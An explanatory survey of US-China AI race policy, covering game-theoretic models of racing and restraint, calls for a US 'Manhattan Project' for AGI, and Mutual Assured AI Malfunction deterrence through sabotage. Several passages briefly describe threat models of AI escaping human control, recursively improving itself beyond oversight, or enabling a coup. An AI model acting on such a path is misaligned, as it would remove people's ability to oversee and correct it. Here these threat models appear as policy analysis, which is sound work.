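People who accept this argument still disagree about what governments should do. The most modest proposal is limited dialogue. In 2024 Brakel wanted Western governments to use an upcoming meeting of national AI safety institutes and a summit in Paris to keep Chinese experts talking about tests and company obligations. Rendall and colleagues favour joint safety research. They think that even research by one country would help if it published the results, because no state gains when a rival loses control of its AI. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Such measures need little trust, but they don't slow AI development.

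Under a conditional slowdown, each country would hold back as long as the other did, or whenever tests showed that its systems were becoming unsafe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a range of possible rules, from compulsory safety tests to a joint decision not to build AGI while the risks remain too high. A slowdown would be far more demanding than dialogue, since each government would need to monitor the other and punish cheating.

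The most demanding proposal is a ban on superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. Like a slowdown, the ban is conditional, but it would stop work until somebody shows that it is safe, rather than let it continue until somebody finds a danger.

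The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that stopping would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and pointed to Alibaba's plan for superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion. That is a fair objection to a ban by the United States alone, but it doesn't settle whether both countries would gain from stopping together. Rendall and colleagues have a different doubt. They think that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and that steering AI development may be more feasible than restricting it.

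### A model of cutting corners

Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to ask when restraint serves a country's own interest. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, built an early model that later ones draw on. It works as follows:

- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
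- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds AI first.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

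When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

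With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. If two teams halve their enmity, it falls to zero. Knowledge makes things worse. If each of two bitter rivals learns its own capability, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent, and it is just as high if both also learn each other's. (Ding's point that extra teams can reduce the danger holds when teams know only their own capability and skill counts for much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against a large field.)

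When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. This supports the hawks' claim that a longer lead lets the leader be more careful. But reducing enmity works just as well, and the two remedies can conflict. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.8. If the leader increases its lead to 0.6 through measures that raise enmity to 1, its safety falls to 0.6. Chip controls could have this effect, although nobody has measured lead or enmity for the United States and China.

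In the model, a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory, so the model cannot describe a government that fears extinction much more than defeat.

### When holding back pays

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines the common claim that "if we don't build it, then they will". The claim treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Whether the race has this structure depends on how much each side values the possible outcomes.

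In an invented example, the United States and China each choose once whether to race. If both hold back, each gets 0.8. Winning safely is worth 1, a rival's safe victory is worth 0.3, and a catastrophe is worth 0. If only one country races, it wins, but catastrophe has probability *q*, so its expected payoff is 1 − *q* and the other country's is 0.3 × (1 − *q*). If both race, each has an even chance of winning and catastrophe has probability *p*, so each country's expected payoff is 0.65 × (1 − *p*).

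| Case | *q* | *p* | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| High risk | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.195 |

The low-risk case is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (0.90 against 0.80) or races (0.52 against 0.27). Both therefore race and get 0.52, although each would have got 0.80 if both had held back.

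In the middle case, a country does best by copying its rival. If the rival holds back, holding back is better (0.80 against 0.70), but if the rival races, racing is better (0.39 against 0.21). This is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, one where both countries race and one where neither does. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the contest over superintelligence has this form, which it calls a trust dilemma.

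In the high-risk case, holding back is best whatever the rival does. Even if the rival races, a country gets 0.21 by holding back and 0.195 by racing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also end up with a trust dilemma, after starting from a prisoner's dilemma and revising its payoffs in steps. They first lower the value of a race between both countries because of the risks, but racing remains the better choice whatever the other country does. The result changes only when they also lower the value of racing alone and raise the value of mutual restraint. Similarly, in the example above, mutual restraint is stable only if racing alone is dangerous enough (*q* above 0.2), however dangerous a two-sided race may be. Many warnings about races focus on *p*, but the argument for restraint depends at least as much on *q*.

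The two philosophers take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. They consider such certainty unrealistic, but many hawks think it is nearly justified.

### How the hawks' replies change the numbers

One reply is that leaders may think the risk is low, and they will act on their own estimates of *q* and *p*. If both governments believe they are in the low-risk case but are actually in the high-risk one, both will race, and each will have an expected value of 0.195. The reply is plausible as a prediction, and Rendall and colleagues themselves write that the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. But it doesn't show that racing is wise, and a cooperation advocate would take it as a reason to change leaders' minds. Safety-concerned hawks can make a stronger argument, that *q* really is low when the country racing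 alone is careful and far ahead. If a long American lead brought *q* down to 0.1, racing alone would be worth 0.90, more than mutual restraint.

The two governments may not believe each other. Distrust doesn't change the payoffs, only how likely each government thinks its rival is to hold back. In the middle case, a country should hold back only if it is at least 64 percent confident that its rival will do the same. Inspections could raise that confidence. Distrust makes no difference in the other two cases, because the best choice there does not depend on what the rival does.

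Leaders may also regard a rival's victory as nearly as bad as a catastrophe, which would lower the 0.3 assigned to that outcome. If the value falls to 0, a country that holds back while its rival races gets nothing. In the high-risk case it would then do better to race, for an expected 0.15. Any value below about 0.27 turns that case into a coordination game. In the middle case, the confidence needed for holding back rises from 64 to 75 percent. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might come to think this way, as some did during the Cold War when they said "better dead than Red". But this reply gives no reason to race against a country that is holding back, because the value of a rival's victory does not affect that choice.

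Hawks could also question the value of 0.8 for mutual restraint. If restraint only postponed the contest and made it safe, each country would still have an even chance of getting 1 or 0.3, for an average of 0.65. Racing alone, at 0.70, would then be better even when *q* is 0.3. Restraint is worth 0.8 only if it gives the two countries something more, such as a share in the benefits or protection against later domination. A pause without such terms might not last.

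### When one country is ahead

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard, rather than two equal countries as in the example. Each chooses between pausing, which is completely safe, and racing, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage; *C* is the harm from a catastrophe. Unlike in Armstrong's model, a catastrophe can be far worse than defeat.

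They find four possible "worlds":

- **Safe Harmony:** both countries pause.
- **Preemption:** both race.
- **Trust:** each will pause if it expects the other to.
- **Subversion:** the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

Which world the countries are in depends mostly on *C*, which is how much worse a catastrophe is than losing, divided by how much better winning is than losing. Suppose the countries are level, the winner takes everything, and luck plays only a small part. By the formulas in the appendix, a mutual pause becomes stable when *C* reaches about 1.6. A mutual race is also stable until *C* reaches about 8.9, so between these values the outcome depends on trust. Above 8.9, each country would pause even if the other raced. A smaller prize for the winner lowers both thresholds.

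The paper also argues that governments increasingly see losing control as very harmful, citing expert statements, polls and the new AI safety institutes. Most of that evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, before the Trump administration took office. The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the ban. Dung is another author, so the three recent papers against racing are less independent than they look. The 15 percent risk is a judgement drawn from surveys, and it stays the same whether one country races or both do.

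Two reports from RAND, which does not campaign for a ban, reached related results. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, compares strategies under different beliefs about costs and timing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) found that adding shared existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

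Subversion matters most for American policy. If the frontrunner's lead is large enough to win 88 percent of the time when both countries make the same choice, the same formulas imply that it will pause once *C* reaches about 1.4, whatever the laggard does. The laggard will keep racing until *C* reaches about 3.6, because a pause by the leader is the laggard's best chance to catch up. A long lead therefore makes Washington more willing to pause, as hawks say, but makes Beijing less willing. That counts against Anthropic's view that China will have more reason to settle when it is far behind. However, the model leaves out the possibility that Washington could pay Beijing to stop, roughly as Aschenbrenner proposes.

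## Calls for a US Manhattan Project for AGI

If an American lead matters as much as hawks believe, the government might build AGI itself, or at least fund and guard its development. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that produced the first atomic bombs. Aschenbrenner predicted a similar project for AGI in June 2024, and a commission that advises Congress proposed one five months later.

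Aschenbrenner's version is mainly a forecast. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that the US will have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, because no startup can handle superintelligence. The government might work with the laboratories as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and move the most important researchers to a secure site. He does not expect outright nationalisation.

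The commission wanted Congress to act. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) puts AGI first among its ten key recommendations, and all 12 commissioners, from both parties, approved the report. They asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. They suggested two measures:

- Congress would let the executive branch sign contracts lasting several years with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and would provide the money.
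- The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in a system that lets urgent government orders jump the queue.

The commissioners left the project's design open. Commissioner Michael Kuiken said in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies, but that they had "sort of left that to the executive branch". In a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, his colleague Jacob Helberg suggested faster permits for data centres.

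### The commission's evidence about China

Helberg also told Reuters that China "is racing towards AGI", but the commission published no evidence for this. Its 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always when recommending that the United States build it.

The chapter on technology, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), is good evidence that China wants a strong AI industry, but not that it is racing to AGI. China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, spends heavily on it and is developing it for uncrewed weapons and military decision-making. But the commission described China's success as "mixed", and judged that the United States was ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. It cited an estimate that Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. To show a race to AGI, the commission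 would have needed more specific evidence, such as a state programme with that goal and a budget to match.

The commission also received classified briefings and puts some of what it learns in a classified annex, so its members may have known more than they published. However, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said in written testimony to a House committee in April 2026 that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers.

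The recommendation is also unclear about what Congress would fund. It first defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains, which fits the common use of the term. It then adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to superintelligence. The chapter also refers to a model called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. This error suggests that nobody with much technical knowledge checked the text, though it doesn't make the policy wrong.

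*Two Loops* (2026), a more recent working paper for the commission, argues that China can use open models in its factories, collect data there and so build an advantage that does not depend on the most advanced chips. An AGI project would do little to counter that advantage, because reaching AGI first would not by itself give American factories the same data.

### Objections from people worried about catastrophe

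Some people in the safety community felt partly responsible. One commenter in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* wrote that "we contributed to this", because many important people had read Aschenbrenner. His readers included Ivanka Trump, who reshared the essays in September 2024, as Brakel noted at the time.

Tegmark rejected the proposal in a statement that November. He called an AGI race a "suicide race", arguing that a system better than humans at general problem-solving would also be better at AI research and could improve itself faster than anyone could control it. He wanted the United States to build powerful but controllable tools for science, industry and defence instead. He also accused the commission of scientific fraud for suggesting that AGI was almost certainly controllable. That accusation is overstated, because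 the recommendation does not address control. The omission is still serious, since even Aschenbrenner describes controlling much smarter systems as an unsolved problem.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, made a different objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that a Manhattan Project assumes rivals will tolerate it, but that a huge site would be easy to see and China would have every reason to sabotage it rather than accept permanent inferiority. They proposed basing deterrence on that threat of sabotage, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Their objection does not depend on whether anyone can control the AI, so it might persuade an official whom Tegmark's would not.

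### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman combined these objections into a single argument in December 2024. For the sake of argument, they accept the assumptions that would make a race worthwhile, including that superintelligence is near and that its builder would gain a lot, and ask what else follows from them.

The first assumption is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. This would require a sudden jump in military power and new systems that could defeat nuclear deterrents. If progress were gradual, other countries could keep up with their own projects or intervene in time. The second assumption is that governments act rationally, care most about their own survival and understand what superintelligence could do. A government that did not understand this would have no reason to race.

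The first danger is a preventive war, in which a rival decides that a limited attack on data centres or chip factories is less risky than waiting. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which players who had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. They think the United States could avoid a serious risk of war in only three cases:

- **Its rivals don't realise what is at stake.** But then they are not racing, so the United States has no need to race either.
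- **It keeps the project secret.** Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely to work, because rivals could watch energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
- **Its rivals think they can win.** Then the race is close, and the United States doesn't have the lead that was supposed to buy time for safety.

Chinese spies could steal poorly secured research, letting China keep pace with less effort, as the Soviet Union did using secrets from the original Manhattan Project. Better security would make theft harder but give China more reason to attack.

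The second danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would be disastrous if it escaped control, and a sudden leap in capability would leave very little time to develop new ways to control it. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely loss of control is.

The third danger, which remains even if the project succeeds, is that a race to protect democracy from China might end it in the United States. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have an overwhelming advantage over other Americans as well as foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman want a superintelligence to refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers should, but they doubt that a hurried and secret project would leave time to work out whose rules it should follow.

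They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They therefore think even imperfect inspections could be enough. They expect monitoring to be feasible because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, though they concede that more efficient algorithms or training spread over many sites would make it harder.

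### How far the argument reaches

As in other models of the race, the result depends on assigning a low value to racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a country would need to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival would also hold back before doing so itself. Katzke and Futerman give reasons for a low value, but the exact number is only an illustration.

Because Katzke and Futerman's argument assumes a sudden leap, it works well against Aschenbrenner, who expects both an intelligence explosion and the defeat of nuclear deterrents, but less well against someone who wants a government project for a large but not decisive advantage. The commission wrote about tipping the balance of power and reaping economic benefits, which a country could do without being able to disarm China. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a state might gain from AGI by spreading it through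 its economy, whoever developed it first. Much of the trap they describe doesn't apply to an official with these more limited aims, but that official also lacks the main reason to hurry.

Uncertainty could also lead countries into a race well before either had good reason to start a war. If leaders in both countries saw a 10 percent chance that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, that might justify an expensive project as insurance, but it would hardly justify attacking a nuclear power. The danger would grow as the evidence became clearer, so a government might enter the race while the risk was low and then find it hard to leave.

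The claim that a country has no reason to race against unaware rivals also overlooks that a hawk might want the US to finish before China recognises the importance of AGI. This would be a real reason to start early, but a public programme named after the Manhattan Project would probably alert China.

A model in which states care only about survival does not easily account for the danger to democracy. Citizens have good reason to fear a president or a company with unlimited power, but the person who expects to hold that power may not see it as a drawback. The danger gives Congress and the public a strong reason to oppose such a project, but it is a weaker reason to expect governments to hold back.

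Even on their own assumptions, restraint depends on what an agreement can achieve. In one of their examples, Washington sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If Washington considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build. An agreement would change that choice only if it cut the chance of China building one to below 10 percent, or if Washington also counted the risks of war and domestic tyranny.

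### What one project could do better

The best argument for a central project is that it might make AI harder to steal and its development easier to stop. Commercial laboratories are poorly protected against a determined state. A government project could vet its staff, isolate its computers from the internet and use the intelligence services to catch spies. It could also end the rivalry among American companies, which would continue even if the US were ahead of China. The head of the project could then delay a dangerous training run without falling behind a domestic competitor.

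Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, weighed these benefits in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and tentatively concluded that centralising would be a mistake. It found the security benefit uncertain, because a single national project would also attract much greater efforts to steal from it, and because the government could help several companies improve their defences. The effect on racing was also unclear, because American companies would stop competing but China might speed up. Forethought worried most about concentrated power, since several developers can check one another, while a single project tied to the government would have few rivals at home.

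Katzke and Futerman add that extreme security might put off talented researchers, and that a project in one place would be easier to destroy in a single attack. These drawbacks are real, but they don't rule out a central project in every case. If several companies were about to build superintelligence and none would stop, a single accountable project might be the safer choice. Unlike the commission's programme, which would exist to win a race, it would need a charter that made safety the goal and allowed it to pause.

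The commission's version would also miss most of the benefits. It would fund several companies without merging them, so they could keep competing and no single person could stop them all. AGI would arrive sooner but would not necessarily be more secure.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (2025) that such a project could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed. Epoch assumed that the government would combine the country's AI resources and spend the same share of national income as the Apollo moon programme did at its peak (about 0.8 percent, or some $240 billion a year), and that the project could obtain enough chips and electricity. It estimated only computing power, not whether the result would be AGI. Private investment has weakened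 the case for federal money. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (August 2026) described a rapid build-out of AI infrastructure that was already under way.

### The Genesis Mission

The closest thing to an official Manhattan Project for AI is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The mission is run by the Department of Energy, which inherited the wartime project's laboratories. The department is to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in a shared platform where researchers can train scientific models and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate experiments. The work covers fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology, critical materials and quantum science.

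Unlike the commission's proposal, the order seeks faster scientific discovery and doesn't set AGI as a goal. It doesn't place the leading laboratories under government direction or give AI supplies a DX rating, and its spending depends on money from Congress. Companies take part as partners and continue to build their own frontier models. The mission could still speed up AI development, and it would give the government experience running large AI systems, which might make a later AGI project easier to start.

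The commission has since moved on to other priorities. Its top recommendation in November 2025 was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The following summer, the Congressional Research Service considered government stakes in AI companies as a way to share the wealth that AI might create. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs until the end of 2028, so it could still come true.

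## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Cooperation advocates cite the danger of a preventive attack as a reason not to race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang tried to use the same danger to create stability through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the central idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Leading states have little reason to bid for dominance if each expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither Cold War superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

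### What the strategy proposes

MAIM is the deterrence part of a three-part strategy. The second part, nonproliferation, is meant to stop terrorists and other rogue actors from using AI to hack infrastructure or design viruses, mainly by keeping advanced chips and the most dangerous models away from them. The third, competitiveness, covers the ordinary rivalry between states, with each using AI to strengthen its economy and armed forces.

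Most AI development could continue under MAIM. Its main target is what the paper calls an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems do AI research without human researchers. This might turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, or produce a system that nobody can control. A rival government would have reason to stop it in either case, so hawks and cooperation advocates could support the same threat without agreeing on which outcome is more likely.

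States would escalate in steps, from espionage to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres. As a last resort, they might threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest steps gives the other side a chance to back down. The strategy also calls for talks about which projects each state would find intolerable, and eventually for inspections, so that governments don't have to rely only on spies.

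Hawks would keep their chip controls and could go on competing for military and commercial advantage. Hendrycks and Schmidt emphasized these competitive benefits in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, presenting MAIM as a way to maintain strategic advantage and restrain rivals. Cooperation advocates would get a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on goodwill, since a bid for dominance would probably fail and might start a war.

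This kind of deterrence would also require hawks to give up the prospect of a decisive American lead and cooperation advocates to accept a peace that depends on a standing threat of attack.

### When the threat is enough

Suppose a state is considering a bid for superintelligence. Let *d* be the chance that its rivals detect the project in time, and *s* the chance that their sabotage then works. *G* is what the state gains if it succeeds and *K* is what it loses if they stop it. If staying out is worth zero, the threat deters the state when

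(1 − *ds*)*G* < *dsK*

Equivalently, *ds*, the overall chance of being stopped, must exceed *G*/(*G* + *K*). For example, if the gain is 100 and the loss is 50, that chance must exceed two-thirds.

| *d* | *s* | *K* | Chance of being stopped | Expected gain | Expected cost | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 50 | 0.81 | 19 | 40.5 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 50 | 0.45 | 55 | 22.5 | No |
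| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.81 | 19 | 8.1 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 200 | 0.45 | 55 | 90 | Yes |

The first two rows differ only in the chance that saboteurs notice the bid in time. Equally skilled saboteurs deter the bid when that chance is 90 percent, but not when it is 50 percent.

In the third row, the state loses little by being stopped. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised this problem within days of the strategy's release, in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, the objection was that a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. If so, the state may as well try.

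One way round this, shown in the fourth row, is to threaten something worse than the loss of the project. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting frontier AI, discusses this option in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). He uses deterrence theory's distinction between deterrence by denial, where the attacker expects to fail, and deterrence by punishment, where it expects to be worse off even if it succeeds. He thinks sabotage alone probably can't guarantee failure, so a MAIM threat would have to include punishment, which is more likely to escalate.

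He also thinks *G* could be enormous, because a government may believe that if it doesn't dominate, it will be dominated. If that fear adds 150 to the value of success, the required chance of being stopped rises to 83 percent, and even the saboteurs in the first row cannot reach that level. But governments are often averse to risk, as Abecassis notes, and might avoid an expensive project that would probably fail even if the average result looked good. And if sabotage works in both directions, a state that stays out has less to fear because it can still stop its rival.

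The threat must also be credible, meaning that the saboteur would rather attack than let the rival succeed. Suppose that China's leaders rate being dominated as a loss of 100 and a nuclear war as a loss of 1,000, and that they see a 50 percent chance that an American project would lead to domination. If sabotage would work nine times in ten, it would cut their expected loss from domination from 50 to 5. Attacking is then worthwhile only if it carries less than a 4.5 percent risk of nuclear war. If they see only a 10 percent chance of domination, the risk of war must be below 0.9 percent. A government that is unsure about superintelligence would therefore probably use only mild sabotage, which may not be enough.

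### Seeing the project and drawing the line

The value of *d* depends on what one country can learn about another's laboratories. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's supporters admit. A state might miss a sudden advance, or attack because it wrongly believed one had happened. Abecassis adds that even developers often can't predict what their next model will be able to do, and that a model's abilities can grow considerably after its main training.

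Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race without MAIM would have the same poor visibility. That is true, but it supports MAIM only as an improvement on an uncontrolled race and doesn't show that the threat would deter anyone. Their better answer is that most AI companies have lax security, so well-resourced states can already learn a good deal.

They expect states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would later improve visibility. Abecassis finds this circular because a state can't credibly threaten to punish conduct it could detect only through those inspections. It could threaten other targets instead, but that would look like blackmail. The plan isn't entirely circular, since spies can supply some evidence before inspections begin, but a MAIM regime would depend heavily on the quality of that spying in its early years.

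This creates a trade-off over security. Delaney concludes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should not want laboratories to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals need to be able to see inside and interfere. Under MAIM, a laboratory would have to keep out terrorists while remaining open to Chinese intelligence, a policy few American politicians would want to defend. Aschenbrenner's plan, by contrast, requires laboratories to keep rivals out.

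A state that can see a rival's work must still decide when to act. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Wildeford and Delaney point out that nothing in AI development is as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. A country could move towards superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja name the intelligence recursion as a red line, but add that threats can work without a precise red line. For example, American generals have said they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive the attack would have to be.

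Vague threats can deter. But a cyberattack that blacked out much of the United States would be obvious, whereas research is automated gradually, behind closed doors and partly for ordinary commercial reasons. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that a threshold as loose as "AGI" would be useless. They would rely on continuing talks to define the threshold more precisely, and on small acts of sabotage to show a rival that it had crossed it.

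### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Sabotage would be less effective if AI development did not depend on a few large sites. Wildeford and Delaney think developers might spread training across many places and hide data centres or build them underground, and could rebuild what an attack destroyed. Abecassis expects attacks on software to only delay developers, because they can return to an earlier saved version of a model. He notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached.

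Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier development still needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to bury. The supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough for a powerful state to block it for months or years. Protecting all of this would take time and money that a country in an AI race would rather spend on research. Their argument is the stronger one for now, but it depends on training remaining this concentrated. A reader who replied to Delaney's review assumed that efficiency improves about threefold a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years, and saboteurs would have far more sites to find.

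Stronger defences could also make MAIM more dangerous before they made it ineffective. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, a missile strike would be the only threat left. A government would then have to choose between doing nothing and something close to war. This is why Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to avoid hardening their projects, although each state has an obvious motive to harden its own.

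Hendrycks and Khoja also argue, more modestly, that even if a rival pressed on, sabotage and the need to guard against it would slow the rival down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Abecassis has seen something similar in war games, where the American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's projects and both sides carried on more slowly. Anyone who wants more time for safety research might welcome the delay, but it isn't deterrence, because neither side gives up. Both sides also become more secretive and hostile as they continue.

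### Whether one nuclear power would attack another

Hendrycks and Khoja cite American cyber policy as proof that vague threats work, but the same policy also weakens their argument. Wildeford and Delaney point out that under the policy, as stated in the 2018 American nuclear posture review, China would risk a nuclear response if it launched a damaging cyberattack on an American AI project. It is unclear whether a data centre would count as critical enough to prompt one, but that uncertainty would deter a saboteur just as it deters anyone tempted to attack the power grid. A missile strike would be even riskier. Delaney notes that China's long-range missiles don't seem able to deliver a strike that Americans could tell was non-nuclear.

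Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for superintelligence is itself the aggressive act, and they reject the RAND commentary's description of threatened sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". They expect attitudes to change as officials understand what is at stake, and note that MAD would also have seemed absurd in 1930. This may be a reasonable moral defence of sabotage, but it does little to reduce the danger of retaliation. The country under attack would decide whether to retaliate, and Americans would be unlikely to regard a Chinese strike on a commercial data centre as self-defence.

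Many critics argue that MAIM compares poorly with MAD. Wildeford and Delaney list what made nuclear deterrence work, including attacks that everyone could see and trace, and a retaliatory force that was almost certain to survive and succeed. AI sabotage has none of these features to the same degree. Hendrycks and Khoja say the comparison was only meant to help explain MAIM. Under MAD, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM they threaten to disable a project before it becomes dangerous, so the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

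That answers part of the criticism, but it creates a difficulty for their account of escalation. Small acts of sabotage can warn a rival only if the rival knows they are deliberate and can guess who is behind them. If a data centre fails for no apparent reason, the rival has no reason to take it as a warning. A state that wants to warn a rival therefore has to give up some of its deniability, and with it some of its protection against reprisal.

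They suggest American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons as a different precedent. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the case shows that a powerful state may sabotage a weaker one's programme, but is much less useful for predicting what China would dare to do to the United States. Other countries matter too. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

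Delaney's review of the debate tries to estimate the probability that the whole argument holds. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that its sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. The product is about 25 percent. These are one analyst's judgements, but separating the steps makes it easier to see where people disagree. The reader mentioned above thought low-level sabotage about 95 percent likely and direct strikes only 20 percent likely, so on that view the most likely future has a lot of sabotage but little deterrence.

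### How much warning automated research leaves

Deterrence by sabotage assumes that a rival has time to react. Abecassis worries that an intelligence recursion could produce superintelligence in only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. Delaney thinks MAIM works best when AI progress is moderately fast, because China would notice too late if progress were too fast and could keep up without attacking if it were too slow.

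Even a recursion lasting several months might be too fast for gradual escalation. Suppose an intelligence service needs three months to confirm that a recursion has begun, and its government then spends four months on warnings, covert sabotage and negotiations before considering anything more drastic. An 18-month recursion would leave plenty of time for these steps, but a five-month one would end before they were finished. Leaders who expected the shorter period would have to skip the early steps or act on weaker evidence. Faster research would therefore make deterrence less likely to work, and make any attacks more severe and more often mistaken.

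Automation may also shorten the warning before any recursion begins. In October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggested that the early stages of an intelligence explosion were arguably already visible, because AI coding agents had become crucial to building AI. Hendrycks and Khoja draw their line at fully autonomous research and exclude work in which AI only assists. But if people have already handed over most of the work, the last step could be small and quick. A laboratory might cross the line by removing a few human approvals, without constructing a building or making an unusual purchase that a satellite or an informant could detect.

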